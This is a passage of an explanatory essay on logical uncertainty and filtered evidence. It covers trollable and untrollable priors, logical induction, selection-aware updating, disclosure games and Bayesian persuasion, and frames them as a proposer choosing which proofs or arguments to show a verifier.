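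This reasoner turned out to be trollable as well, although the conditions are a little stricter:

| What the reasoner conditions on | When the proposer can push x down | When the proposer can push x up |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem itself | Credence in x is strictly between 0 and 1 | The same |
| The fact that the theorem is provable | Credence in "x is not refutable" is strictly between 0 and 1 | Credence in "x is provable" is strictly between 0 and 1 |

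In the second row, the proposer halves the reasoner's odds that x is not refutable. The reasoner believes the axioms are sound, so it holds that x can be true only if x is not refutable. Its credence in x must therefore fall too.

Demski also showed that a proposer can troll many statements at once by inserting extra theorems at regular intervals while the reasoner continues to learn theorems in its usual order. On the nth occasion, the proposer takes the first n statements that meet the conditions for both directions, halves the odds of each at least n times, and then doubles them at least n times. The swings get larger as n grows, and the reasoner's credences in some statements never settle. Convergence therefore cannot be guaranteed for every order of proof, though it may still occur for well-chosen orders.

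### Would predicting the proposer help?

The proposer described so far has to know the reasoner's credences and search for theorems the reasoner finds unlikely. Demski at first had a little hope that a reasoner could be safe from any proposer with less computing power. A follow-up in May 2016 showed that even a simple and predictable proposer is enough.

One half was a convenient cutoff. Smaller reductions in the odds at each step only slow the proposer down, provided that together they still bring the odds toward zero. Suppose the proposer shows "if x then y" for a series of theorems y, and the reasoner gets better at anticipating them, so that its credences in them, given x, might run 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The reasoner is then 99.9% confident of the thousandth theorem in advance. But the product of these credences still tends to zero, and after 1,023 theorems the odds of x have fallen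 by a factor of 1,024.

A faster learner would be safe. If its credences ran 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, their product would never fall below 1/2, and the odds would never fall below half their starting value. Demski showed that no computable reasoner of this kind can learn that fast if the proposer eventually goes through every theorem. The proof concerns the GLS version, but the idea is easier to state for the plain one. The product of the first n credences is the reasoner's credence, given x, that the first n theorems are all true. If this product always stayed above some positive number, the reasoner would assign positive probability to all the theorems of arithmetic being true together. A program could then use the reasoner's credences and coin tosses to decide sentences one at a time, with some chance of ending up with a complete and consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic,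 but no program can have such a chance, even with coin tosses.

So a single proposer, working through the theorems in a fixed order, can troll every reasoner of this kind without knowing anything about their credences. Even a reasoner with much more computing power than the proposer and excellent methods for predicting sequences might fail to predict it well enough. Demski saw only three ways to avoid this: make the distribution uncomputable, make it incoherent, or weaken its powers of prediction.

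Speed does help if the reasoner has already proved a theorem by the time the proposer presents it, because the reasoner then has nothing left to update on. This fails if the reasoner changes its search order in anticipation of the proposer, since the proposer would then be steering the search. A reasoner that searches for proofs on its own might also find them in an order that misleads it. Demski was more worried about this than about outside manipulation, and treated the troll mainly as a picture of a bad order of proofs inside the reasoner's own theorem prover.

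### Why the martingale property gives no protection

The martingale property, that expected future credence equals present credence, does not prevent this kind of steering. Demski's reasoner has the property and is still trollable.

In the first example, the reasoner starts with a credence of 0.75 in "if x then y". If that statement is true, credence in x will fall to 1/3. If it is false, then x is true and y is false, so credence in x will rise to 1. The expected credence is 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, which equals the present credence. But "if x then y" is a theorem, so the second outcome cannot happen, and the proposer knows this. The expectation is correct under the reasoner's own distribution, but that distribution gives a weight of 1/4 to an impossible outcome.

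The reasoner would not find the fall to 1 in 1,025 particularly surprising, because it starts with a credence of about 0.5 that all ten of the theorems used to push x down are true. It would expect to see roughly this fall if x were false. The climb from there to 1,024 in 1,025 would surprise it much more, because by its own calculation the chance that all twenty of the theorems needed are true is 1 in 1,024. Each further swing between the two extremes has the same chance, so the reasoner would give four in a row a chance of about one in a trillion, even though the proposer can produce them on demand.

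A standard theorem guarantees that a martingale confined between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1, but here too that probability is the reasoner's own. The reasoner gives zero probability to all the theorems of arithmetic being true together, so the guarantee does not cover the case that actually occurs. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing reasoners that are smaller than the world they reason about, describes this as a failure of *realizability*, the assumption that the reasoner's prior gives the truth nonzero probability. A computable prior over mathematics contains no correct hypothesis, and the reasoner's credences swing wildly as it learns more theorems.

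Failures like this also occur without logic or a proposer. Demski elsewhere gives the example of a reasoner who is certain that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, and gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5. In fact the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them. With a fair coin, heads will be ten ahead of tails infinitely often and ten behind infinitely often, so the odds keep reaching 1,024 to 1 in both directions. The reasoner obeys the martingale property throughout, but neither of its hypotheses is right. In mathematics, a proposer can cause the same swings deliberately.

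### Doubts about the reasoner

After proving the theorem, Demski described it as concerning but "not yet totally damning" for the GLS approach. By June 2016 Demski had come to doubt the arguments for that approach on other grounds.

One problem was that the reasoner did not respond sensibly to the prospect of its future self having a proof of x, as Demski had designed it to do. GLS specifies what the reasoner should believe if x is provable, but the reasoner could imagine its future self having a proof of x even though x was not provable. Fixing this would require a special link between the reasoner's beliefs and its own theorem prover, and the reasoner would not automatically trust other theorem provers in the same way. Demski thought this objection was probably not fatal.

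The other problem was what it means for a reasoner to endorse its future beliefs. It might expect plans based on those beliefs to turn out well, or it might expect the beliefs to match its current credences conditional on the proofs it will have seen by then. Demski had assumed that the first kind of endorsement more or less required the second. It does if the reasoner knows exactly how it will respond to each proof and trusts that response. But a reasoner that is uncertain about logic often cannot predict what it will conclude, and it can trust those conclusions anyway.

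Abandoning GLS would not by itself make the reasoner safe, because Garrabrant's version of the theorem does not use it. The second doubt matters more, because it removes Demski's main reason for thinking that a good reasoner must learn from proofs by conditioning on them. Logical induction, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents as one answer to logical uncertainty, does not learn this way. Demski's later post *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior that does condition on what it is shown but resists trolling.

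## What must a reasoner give up to resist this steering?

Demski's theorem applies to reasoners that learn a theorem by conditioning on its truth. Two constructions avoid its conclusion by learning differently. A reasoner using Sam Eisenstat's prior, which Demski set out in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, conditions on the fact that someone has asserted the theorem. Logical induction sets its credences as prices in a market instead of conditioning on theorems. A proposer cannot make either reasoner's credence swing forever between near 0 and near 1, but can still mislead both for a long time. Each reasoner also gives up something useful in exchange for this resistance.

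### Conditioning on what the environment asserts

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* reports that when Demski discussed the trolling theorem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, someone remarked that the reasoner was ignoring the source of its information. The example was a ball pit. If someone shows us balls from the pit, what we should conclude about the colours in it depends on whether they pick the balls at random. Demski did not yet have a good way to model the source of a theorem. Eisenstat's prior uses about the simplest model possible, a source that picks at random.

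The reasoner starts with a probability distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive weight. It imagines that the environment asserts an endless series of sentences, drawing each from μ. If a draw contradicts the earlier assertions, the environment throws it away and draws again. A contradiction counts only if it follows from the logic of "and", "or" and "not". For example, "not x" contradicts "x and y". But the environment may assert both x and y if it takes a long proof in arithmetic to show that y rules out x.

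The reasoner's credence in x is the probability that x appears somewhere in this sequence. Demski had already proposed a prior of this kind. Eisenstat's idea was to treat the imagined sequence as the sequence of theorems that the reasoner learns. When the reasoner learns its fifth theorem, it conditions on that sentence being the fifth assertion, not merely on its being true.

If μ gives x a weight of 1%, and the assertions so far neither prove nor refute x, there is at least a 1% chance that the next assertion is x, so the credence in x must be at least 1%. If μ also gives "not x" a weight of 1%, the credence in x is at most 99% by the same argument. In general, the credence in x stays between μ(x) and 1 − μ(not x) until the assertions prove or refute x.

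A proof of "if x then t" still counts against x, but much less than before. A reasoner that conditions on truth discards the cases where x is true and t is false, and nothing replaces them. In Eisenstat's model, if the environment asserts x and later draws "not t", it draws again. x loses credence only because "not t" might now be drawn before x, which would refute x.

The twenty digits show how much difference this makes. Let x be the twin prime conjecture again. Suppose μ gives 1% to x and 1% to "not x". For each digit, it also gives 1% to the statement that the digit is odd and 1% to the statement that it is even. The remaining 58% goes to sentences that so far have no bearing on x. The proposer proves that x implies the actual parity of the first digit, then of the second, and so on:

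| Implications proved | Credence in x, conditioning on truth | Credence in x, conditioning on assertion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.048 |

After the first few steps, the credence in the last column is very close to 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of implications. It cannot fall below 1%, because x always keeps its own share of the weight.

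### What the convergence proof establishes

*An Untrollable Mathematician* also proves that the credence in every sentence converges, even if the environment never settles that sentence. The limit depends only on which sentences the environment eventually asserts, not on their order. If it eventually asserts every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limiting credences respect everything that follows from the axioms.

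The proof relies on most of the weight lying on finitely many sentences. Suppose x has a weight of 1%. Some finite set of sentences, including x, holds 99.95% of the total weight. The sentences outside this set hold the other 0.05%, so the chance that the environment draws one of them before x is less than 5%. The sentences in the set have only finitely many possible assignments of truth values, so after some point new assertions rule out no more of these assignments. From then on, assertions can move the credence in x by only about five percentage points. A larger finite set gives a smaller margin.

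The proof doesn't limit how long this takes, because the proposer can postpone the last relevant assertion indefinitely. It also doesn't rule out large movements between the floor and the ceiling. In the example, the proposer can reverse the fall by proving that "not x" implies the same parities, since each pair of implications settles a digit. Twenty new facts of the same weight can then push the credence up to about 95%. The remaining 18% of the weight is enough for nine more such facts, which would bring the credence down to about 10%. The swings get smaller because the proposer runs out of sentences with enough weight, but the first two are large enough to cause a bad decision.

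The bounds are also very loose for most sentences. Since the weights add up to 1, at most a hundred sentences can have a weight of at least 1%, and at most a million can have a weight of at least one in a million. Someone has to choose the well-protected sentences in advance, and the proposer can move the credence of nearly all the others almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

Tight bounds also block honest evidence. Suppose the reasoner's probability that a certain program has a dangerous flaw cannot fall below 1% without a proof. A proposer then cannot use selected evidence to persuade the reasoner that the risk is one in a million, which is useful if a mistake would be very harmful. But the same bound stops an honest proposer who has a great deal of good evidence short of a proof.

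The reasoner also never learns how its source behaves. After a thousand assertions that all count against x, it still expects the next one to be a random draw from μ. In effect, Eisenstat's prior avoids trolling by giving up predictive power, one of the options Demski had listed in *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*.

### Credences as market prices

Logical induction instead has the reasoner post a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence each day. A share in a sentence x is worth $1 if x is true and nothing if it is false, so the price acts as the reasoner's credence in x. Theorems come from a *deductive process*, a program that adds a finite number of proved sentences to a public list each day. *Logical Induction* compares this process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database. Here the proposer can play that role and decide which theorems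 to add and when.

The reasoner must trade at its posted prices with a large class of *traders*, which are programs that buy and sell based on the price history. On day n, a trader may run for time polynomial in n, although *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the paper, notes that this exact limit is not crucial.

A trader *exploits* the prices if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of truth values that the theorems revealed so far have not ruled out. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has risked $5 by then and gains 50 cents a day forever after.

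A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose someone has proved "x or y" while shares in x cost 20 cents and shares in y cost 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever settles either one.

The *logical induction criterion* requires that no efficient trader can exploit the prices. *Logical Induction* gives an algorithm that meets it for any deductive process. On day n, the algorithm merges the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders into one, capping their losses and giving smaller stakes to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The merged trader's total gain therefore never reaches $1. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the merged trader could too, so no efficient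 trader can.

Such prices always exist because each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must therefore do neither at some price in between.

### Guarantees that hold for every order

Suppose a proposer could make the price of x drop below 40 cents and climb above 60 cents infinitely often. A simple trader could buy a share each time the price fell below 40 cents and sell it once the price rose above 60, without having to predict the swings. It would make at least 20 cents per swing and never risk more than 40. No efficient trader can make unlimited gains at limited risk, so the price of every sentence must eventually settle.

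Unlike the martingale guarantee for Demski's reasoner, this guarantee covers the actual sequence of theorems. The order must be computable, but a program can still choose it in response to the prices, because the prices are also computable. The reasoner does not need to know the order in advance, since its algorithm uses only the theorems revealed so far.

Several other properties hold for every computable order:

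- The price of every revealed theorem tends to $1, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability.
- A sentence that the revealed theorems neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between $0 and $1.
- The limiting prices give a positive probability to any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including theories with infinitely many axioms.

Demski's computable reasoners cannot have the last property for the theorems of arithmetic. Logical induction achieves it by computing daily prices that may be incoherent but converge to coherent prices, which no program can compute. The daily incoherence can be severe. *Logical Induction* gives the example of a reasoner that on day 17 has a credence of 0.12 in "x and y" but only 0.01 in y. Naively dividing the first by the second would give a probability of 1,200% for x given y.

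A proposer can still withhold theorems permanently. If it never reveals a theorem, or anything that settles it by the logic of "and", "or" and "not", the price of that theorem stays below $1 forever. Eisenstat's prior guarantees that revealing the same theorems in a different order leads to the same limit for any sentence they leave open, but the convergence theorem does not guarantee this.

### No guarantee on any given day

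The logical induction criterion concerns only the long run. A reasoner that satisfies it would still do so if every price were set to zero on day 23, or if its prices were changed on any finite number of days. A proposer could therefore completely control a reasoner for the first million days without causing it to violate the criterion.

*Logical Induction* shows that no program can take any theorem and margin of error and name a deadline after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1, even if the deductive process eventually reveals every theorem. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence is provable, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles somewhere below $1 and would eventually miss the deadline for a small enough margin. Logicians have already proved that no general method can decide provability.

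The paper's algorithm limits the number of swings, but the limit is far too high to help. The merged trader never gains as much as $1, and the other traders' scaled losses never exceed $2 in total. The hundredth trader on the list, with its losses capped at $1, has its stakes scaled down by a factor of 2¹⁰¹, so its gains before scaling cannot exceed 3 × 2¹⁰¹ dollars. If it makes 20 cents each time the price of x swings, the price could still swing about 4 × 10³¹ times.

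Now suppose the verifier doesn't have enough computing power to calculate any of the twenty digits itself. On day 10, it must decide whether they add up to more than 90, and the proposer has revealed only the nine high ones. If the proposer later reveals the rest, the probability that logical induction assigns to the claim will fall to zero. But none of the theorems about logical induction restricts that probability on day 10, when the verifier needs it.

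Repetition helps to some extent. Suppose the verifier faces an endless series of such sums, and a fast program can work out the truth about each one before the next comes up. *Logical Induction* proves that the average difference between the price and the truth then tends to zero. The prices will therefore eventually correct for a proposer who shows only the high terms every time, but this result doesn't protect the verifier on a single important sum.

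### How the two constructions compare

| | Eisenstat's prior | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| In the limit | Credences converge, to the same values for every order of the same assertions | Prices converge for every computable order, but perhaps to different values for open sentences |
| At the moment of decision | A fixed floor and ceiling, too loose to help for most sentences | No general bound |
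| Computing cost | Finite for any desired accuracy, but very high | Finite each day, but very high |
| New heuristic arguments | Not recognised | Recognised only after a track record |

Neither construction is practical. To compute a credence under Eisenstat's prior, a program has to list possible sequences of assertions and check them for contradictions. The obvious check goes through every combination of truth values, about a million for twenty elementary sentences and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. The algorithm for logical induction also goes through combinations of truth values, and it searches for suitable prices by trying one set after another. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as "abysmal". There is also no obvious way for a verifier to focus the algorithm's computation on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

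They differ more in how they handle an argument that falls short of proof. Under Eisenstat's prior, sentences affect each other only through logical relations that the environment has asserted. The heuristic argument for the twin prime conjecture asserts no such relation, so it has no effect. *Embedded Agency* similarly criticizes Bayesian priors over mathematics in general, which capture heuristic conjecture poorly unless someone restricts the domain and designs the prior carefully. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* suggests adding other consistency checks, such as one that rejects any sequence contradicting the output of a trusted program. A designer might use such a check to build in trust in a particular prediction method, but would have to decide which methods deserve it.

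Logical induction can learn on its own to trust a method. Suppose an efficient program produces an endless list of statements that are all theorems but take longer and longer to prove. *Logical Induction* proves that the reasoner's credence in the nth statement on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs take. The paper compares the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks many of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results and comes to trust the rest. A heuristic estimator, by contrast, is meant to take account of a good argument as soon as it receives one.

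Waiting for a track record makes it harder to sway the reasoner with a single clever argument, but a proposer can choose what goes into the record. Suppose a heuristic method is right 60% of the time. A proposer with more computing power could check the method's predictions privately and submit only the correct ones, so the method appears never to fail. The proposer could then submit the one wrong prediction it wants the reasoner to accept. The criterion does not rule this out, because a trader who bet against that prediction would win less than a dollar, and only once.

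## How should a verifier read evidence when it knows why it was shown?

Eisenstat's prior models its source as picking sentences at random, and logical induction has no model of its source. Neither allows for a proposer that picks theorems for their effect on the verifier. A verifier can do better if it knows the proposer's selection rule, or can work it out from what the proposer wants, because the choice of theorems is also evidence.

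### The clever arguer

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a "clever arguer" trying to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer cannot legally say anything false but can leave out facts. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have blue stamps. If the buyer, who cannot examine the box, takes every such statement at face value, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make the buyer believe anything.

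The buyer also knows that the arguer chose to mention the stamp, and should condition on that too. For each hypothesis, the buyer should estimate how likely the arguer would be to show this evidence if the hypothesis were true, which can differ a lot from how likely the evidence would be to exist.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The right credence that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Bayes' theorem gives these answers for three possible speakers:

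| How the speaker chooses | Credence that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Decides in advance to report flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they are | 89% |
| Reports three heads, picked at random, if there are at least three | 59% |
| Reports every head and no tails | 6% |

The last speaker has in effect revealed seven tails by not mentioning those flips.

Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome argument. The blue stamp is still evidence, and someone who already knows the subject well has little reason to infer that the arguer is hiding anything new to them. The verifier in the example with the sum of twenty digits likewise needs to correct only its guesses about the hidden digits.

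### Correcting the sum of twenty digits

Suppose the verifier knows that the proposer computes all twenty digits and shows every digit of 5 or more. It sees nine digits that add up to 60. The other eleven must each be between 0 and 4, so the verifier expects them to average 2 instead of 4.5, and it estimates the sum as 60 + 11 × 2 = 82. The true sum is 78, and the estimate from taking the same nine proofs at face value was 109.5.

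| Selection rule | Estimate at face value | Estimate allowing for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Show every digit of 5 or more | 109.5 | 82 |
| Show every digit of 4 or less | 58.5 | 81 |
| Show the three largest digits | 102.5 | about 94 |

The first two proposers have opposite aims, but a verifier that knows their rules reaches nearly the same estimate from either. It also learns much more than it would from nine or eleven digits picked at random, because it can narrow the range of possible values for every hidden digit.

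In the last row, the proposer shows two 9s and an 8. None of the other seventeen digits can be higher than 8, so the verifier counts 4 for each and gets 26 + 68 = 94. (This is slightly too high. A proposer with several 8s had to pick one of them, and if it picked at random, the exact answer is about 91.) The estimate is still well above 78 because the verifier hasn't seen seventeen of the digits.

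Allowing for the rule also restores the martingale property, which means that the verifier's current estimate equals the average it expects for its later estimate. Before seeing anything, a verifier facing the first proposer expects the digits to sum to 90, with ten high digits shown, averaging 7, and ten digits hidden. Its later estimate will average 115 if it counts each hidden digit as 4.5, but 90 if it counts each as 2.

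The correction depends on knowing that the proposer has finished. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky explains that credence in the diamond should rise while the clever arguer is still producing points, then drop sharply when the arguer concludes, because that rules out further points. Likewise, if the proposer reveals its high digits in random order, the verifier should estimate the sum at about 92 after the ninth proof, since more high digits may follow. When the proposer announces that it has no more, the estimate should fall to 82. If the proposer's connection fails after the ninth proof, the estimate should stay at 92, because the proposer did not choose to stop.

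### When is it safe to ignore selection?

The Monty Hall problem is the best-known example of the same mistake. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize. The host then opens door 2, which is empty. Most people conclude that the prize is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 3. This is correct if the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, choosing at random when there are two, the prize is behind door 3 with probability 2/3. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the right one, the prize is certain to be behind door 1.

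Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, examine when a reasoner can ignore the host's rule and update on the content of the message alone. This works if the host was equally likely to send the message in every case that the message leaves open. Statisticians call this condition *coarsening at random*, because the message replaces the full truth with a coarser description. The usual Monty Hall host violates it, because he is certain to open door 2 if the prize is behind door 3, but opens door 2 with probability 1/2 if the prize is behind door 1.

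Sometimes no rule can satisfy the condition for every message. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) has an example with the numbers 1 to 6, where the proposer must say either that the number is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or in {3, 4, 5, 6}. If the number is 1, the proposer has to name the lower set, so the condition requires it to name the lower set for 3 and 4 as well. But if the number is 5, it has to name the upper set, so the condition also requires the upper set for 3 and 4, and the proposer can't do both. Suppose all six numbers are equally likely and the proposer tosses a coin when the number is 3 or 4. A verifier who hears {1, 2, 3, 4} should then give 1 and 2 a probability of 1/3 each and 3 and 4 a probability of 1/6 each, whereas updating on the content alone would give each number 1/4.

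Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is guaranteed to hold for every rule the proposer might use only if no two possible messages can both be true, which leaves a truthful proposer no choice about what to say. Proofs about different digits don't meet this requirement, since "the digit for √101 is 5" and "the digit for √104 is 9" are both true.

A proposer's choice of question does no harm if it doesn't depend on the answer. Grünwald and Halpern describe a procedure that picks one of several sensors at random, independently of the state of the world, and reports whatever that sensor shows. This procedure always satisfies the condition. Similarly, if the proposer had picked nine of the twenty square roots at random before computing anything, 109.5 would be the right estimate, and the run of high digits would be due to chance.

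The verifier cannot confirm from the messages alone that the selection was harmless. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins, which implies that any distribution of messages is compatible with coarsening at random. They add that the compatible explanation may give zero probability to cases the verifier had considered possible. A verifier can therefore sometimes use its background knowledge to reject the assumption of harmless selection, but it needs to know something about the proposer to accept it.

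### How scepticism can force disclosure

So far the proposer has followed a fixed rule, but a proposer that knows how the verifier reads its evidence will adapt. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studies a salesman who wants a buyer to buy as much as possible. The salesman has several pieces of data about the product and may report or conceal each one but cannot misreport it. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the salesman ends up revealing everything relevant. Grossman had already made essentially the same argument, which economists call *unravelling*.

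A single digit is enough to show how it works. The proposer knows the digit, can prove it, and wants the verifier's estimate to be as high as possible. If the proposer stays silent, the verifier should estimate the digit as the average of those a proposer would stay silent about:

| Digits the proposer would hide | Estimate after silence | Hidden digits that it should reveal after all |
|---|---|---|
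| 0 to 9 | 4.5 | 5 to 9 |
| 0 to 4 | 2 | 3 and 4 |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | None |

At each step, the proposers with the best hidden digits do better by revealing them, which lowers the average of the digits that stay hidden. The process stops only when the verifier treats a hidden digit as proof of the worst case, which means counting every hidden digit among the twenty as 0. Showing only the nine high digits would then give an estimate of 60, so the proposer does better to show every digit above 0, which makes the estimate exactly 78.

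A buyer could also avoid manipulation by ignoring the salesman altogether. Milgrom sets this possibility aside because a buyer who has precise information about a product would act against their own interest by disregarding it.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of observations. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. The verifier used the same reasoning to arrive at 94 after seeing the three largest digits. The proposer does not need to announce that it is showing the largest digits, because a proposer that wants a high estimate has a clear incentive to choose them when the verifier has time for only three proofs.

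### When the proposer may have found nothing

Unravelling requires the verifier to know what the proposer has. Milgrom's buyer can in effect check the claim "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggests studying a salesman with an uncertain amount of data but does not do so. Dye (*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, 1985) asks why company managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. In Dye's model, the manager may have no information, and investors cannot tell whether the manager has any.

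Silence doesn't prove the worst case when a seller may have nothing to disclose. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that sellers with bad enough news can then stay silent and pass for uninformed ones.

In the single-digit example, suppose there is some chance that the proposer never managed to compute the digit. The verifier's estimate after silence must then average over proposers that have nothing and proposers that are hiding a low digit. The proposer reveals its digit only if it is higher than this estimate. Solving for an estimate that is consistent with this behaviour gives:

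| Chance that the proposer knows the digit | Digits it reveals | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 to 9 | 0 |
| 90% | 2 to 9 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 4 to 9 | 3.6 |

The verifier's estimates are right on average in every row. But at 50%, it estimates 3.6 both for a proposer hiding a 0 and for an honest proposer that found nothing, although 4.5 would be fair for the honest one.

A verifier that misjudges how much the proposer has found can do much worse. Suppose it thinks the proposer had a 50% chance of computing each of the twenty digits, independently, when the proposer has computed them all. The proposer shows only the eleven digits that are 4 or more, which add up to 68. The verifier counts 3.6 for each of the other nine and estimates the sum at about 101.

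Heuristic arguments are probably closer to this case than to Milgrom's. A verifier can count the digits it has not seen, but nobody has a list of all the considerations that bear on the twin prime conjecture. If the proposer offers no argument against the conjecture, it may be hiding one, or it may have looked and found none.

### Persuading a judge who knows the rule

A proposer can benefit from choosing what evidence to gather, even if it hides nothing and the verifier makes no mistakes. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially assigns guilt a probability of 0.3 and convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full outcome.

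With no investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so in 3/7 of cases when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
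| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

When the investigation points to guilt, the judge's credence in guilt is 30/60 = 0.5, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Credence still averages 0.3, since it is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as with no investigation.

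A single digit gives the same numbers. Suppose the verifier will accept the claim that a digit is 7 or more if its credence reaches 0.5. Three of the ten digits qualify, so its credence starts at 0.3. Before computing anything, the proposer commits to finding out whether the digit is 4 or more and reporting the answer either way. The answer is yes for six of the ten digits, and half of those six are 7 or more, so a yes raises the verifier's credence to 0.5. The verifier therefore accepts the claim 60% of the time. For √101, where the digit is 5, it would accept a false claim.

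Bayes' theorem fixes the average of the judge's future credences but not how they spread around it. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that for any spread with the right average, some investigation produces it. The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision changes abruptly at a credence of 0.5. A prosecutor who only wanted to raise the judge's average credence could not gain. Knowing the selection rule therefore removes the bias from a verifier's estimates, but a proposer can still exploit a verifier that turns its estimate into a yes-or-no decision.

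### Are people sceptical enough?

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested unravelling in a laboratory with 324 people, who played 45 rounds each. In every round, the computer paired a sender with a receiver and showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number to the nearest half. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high.

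If unravelling were complete, senders would reveal every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever a sender said nothing. A receiver who ignored selection entirely would guess 3. Jin and colleagues kept some people in one role throughout and switched others at random between rounds. They told one group the true number and their own earnings after each round:

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
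|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who revealed a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Senders who revealed a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who revealed a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who revealed a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Average number when the sender was silent | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess when the sender was silent | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Receivers lowered their guesses after silence, but not enough. Without feedback, they guessed about half a point too high on average, so a sender with a 2 did better by hiding it. Senders seem to have understood this, since their stated beliefs about the receivers' guesses were accurate on average. But receivers underestimated how often senders revealed a 2 or a 3, and so overestimated how often a silent sender had one. Even people who had played both roles made this mistake.

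Larger rewards did not fix the problem. In an extra round with ten times the usual stakes, receivers still gave up about 9% of the best payoff they could have expected, compared with about 10% before. Showing people how often senders in their session had revealed each number made no significant difference either. Feedback after every round helped. In the last 15 rounds, when the sender stayed silent, receivers who got feedback guessed 1.50 on average, close to the true average of 1.46.

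This test was easy because receivers knew that the sender had the number, knew what the sender wanted, and had only five possibilities to consider. With ten numbers and no feedback, the average guess after silence was 3.42, while the true average was 2.62. A verifier judging mathematical arguments would seldom get the quick feedback that helped people here, because the answer to a hard problem may not be known for years. The experiment is weak evidence of how well an AI verifier would do, but it shows that understanding a proposer's incentives is not always enough to interpret its silence correctly.

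### What the best available argument leaves out

Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about heuristic arguments at the end of their appendix on cherry-picking. If a verifier knows that the proposer chose an argument because it raises the estimate the most, the verifier should also take into account that the proposer found no stronger one.

Accounting for why an argument was shown can reverse its effect. Suppose the proposer may prove only one of twenty digits, always proves the largest, and proves that it is a 6. At face value, the proof raises the verifier's estimate of the digits' sum from 90 to 91.5, because 6 is more than the expected 4.5. But if 6 is the largest digit, the other nineteen are all 6 or less, so the verifier should expect them to average no more than 3 and lower its estimate to 63 or below. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that people can only really trust the theory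 of natural selection after listening to creationists for five minutes.

The reliability of this inference depends on how well the verifier knows what the proposer searched. A weak argument is strong evidence against a high sum if the proposer examined every digit, but the verifier should take it at face value if the proposer examined one digit and stopped.

A heuristic estimator, which receives only the arguments, cannot reason like this. It returns 91.5 whether the proposer chose the digit at random or searched all twenty for the largest. Christiano and colleagues still regard its output as a reasonable belief when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments.

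## Can a computable verifier reason about a proposer whose rule it does not know?

A verifier that does not know the selection rule could try to give some credence to every rule the proposer might be following, and revise those credences as the proposer speaks. A program can do this in principle if the only evidence is which of twenty digits the proposer shows, because there are finitely many possible rules. But no program can do it when the proposer can assert any theorem, as Demski argued in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020). This holds even if the proposer is honest and the verifier can always predict its next statement.

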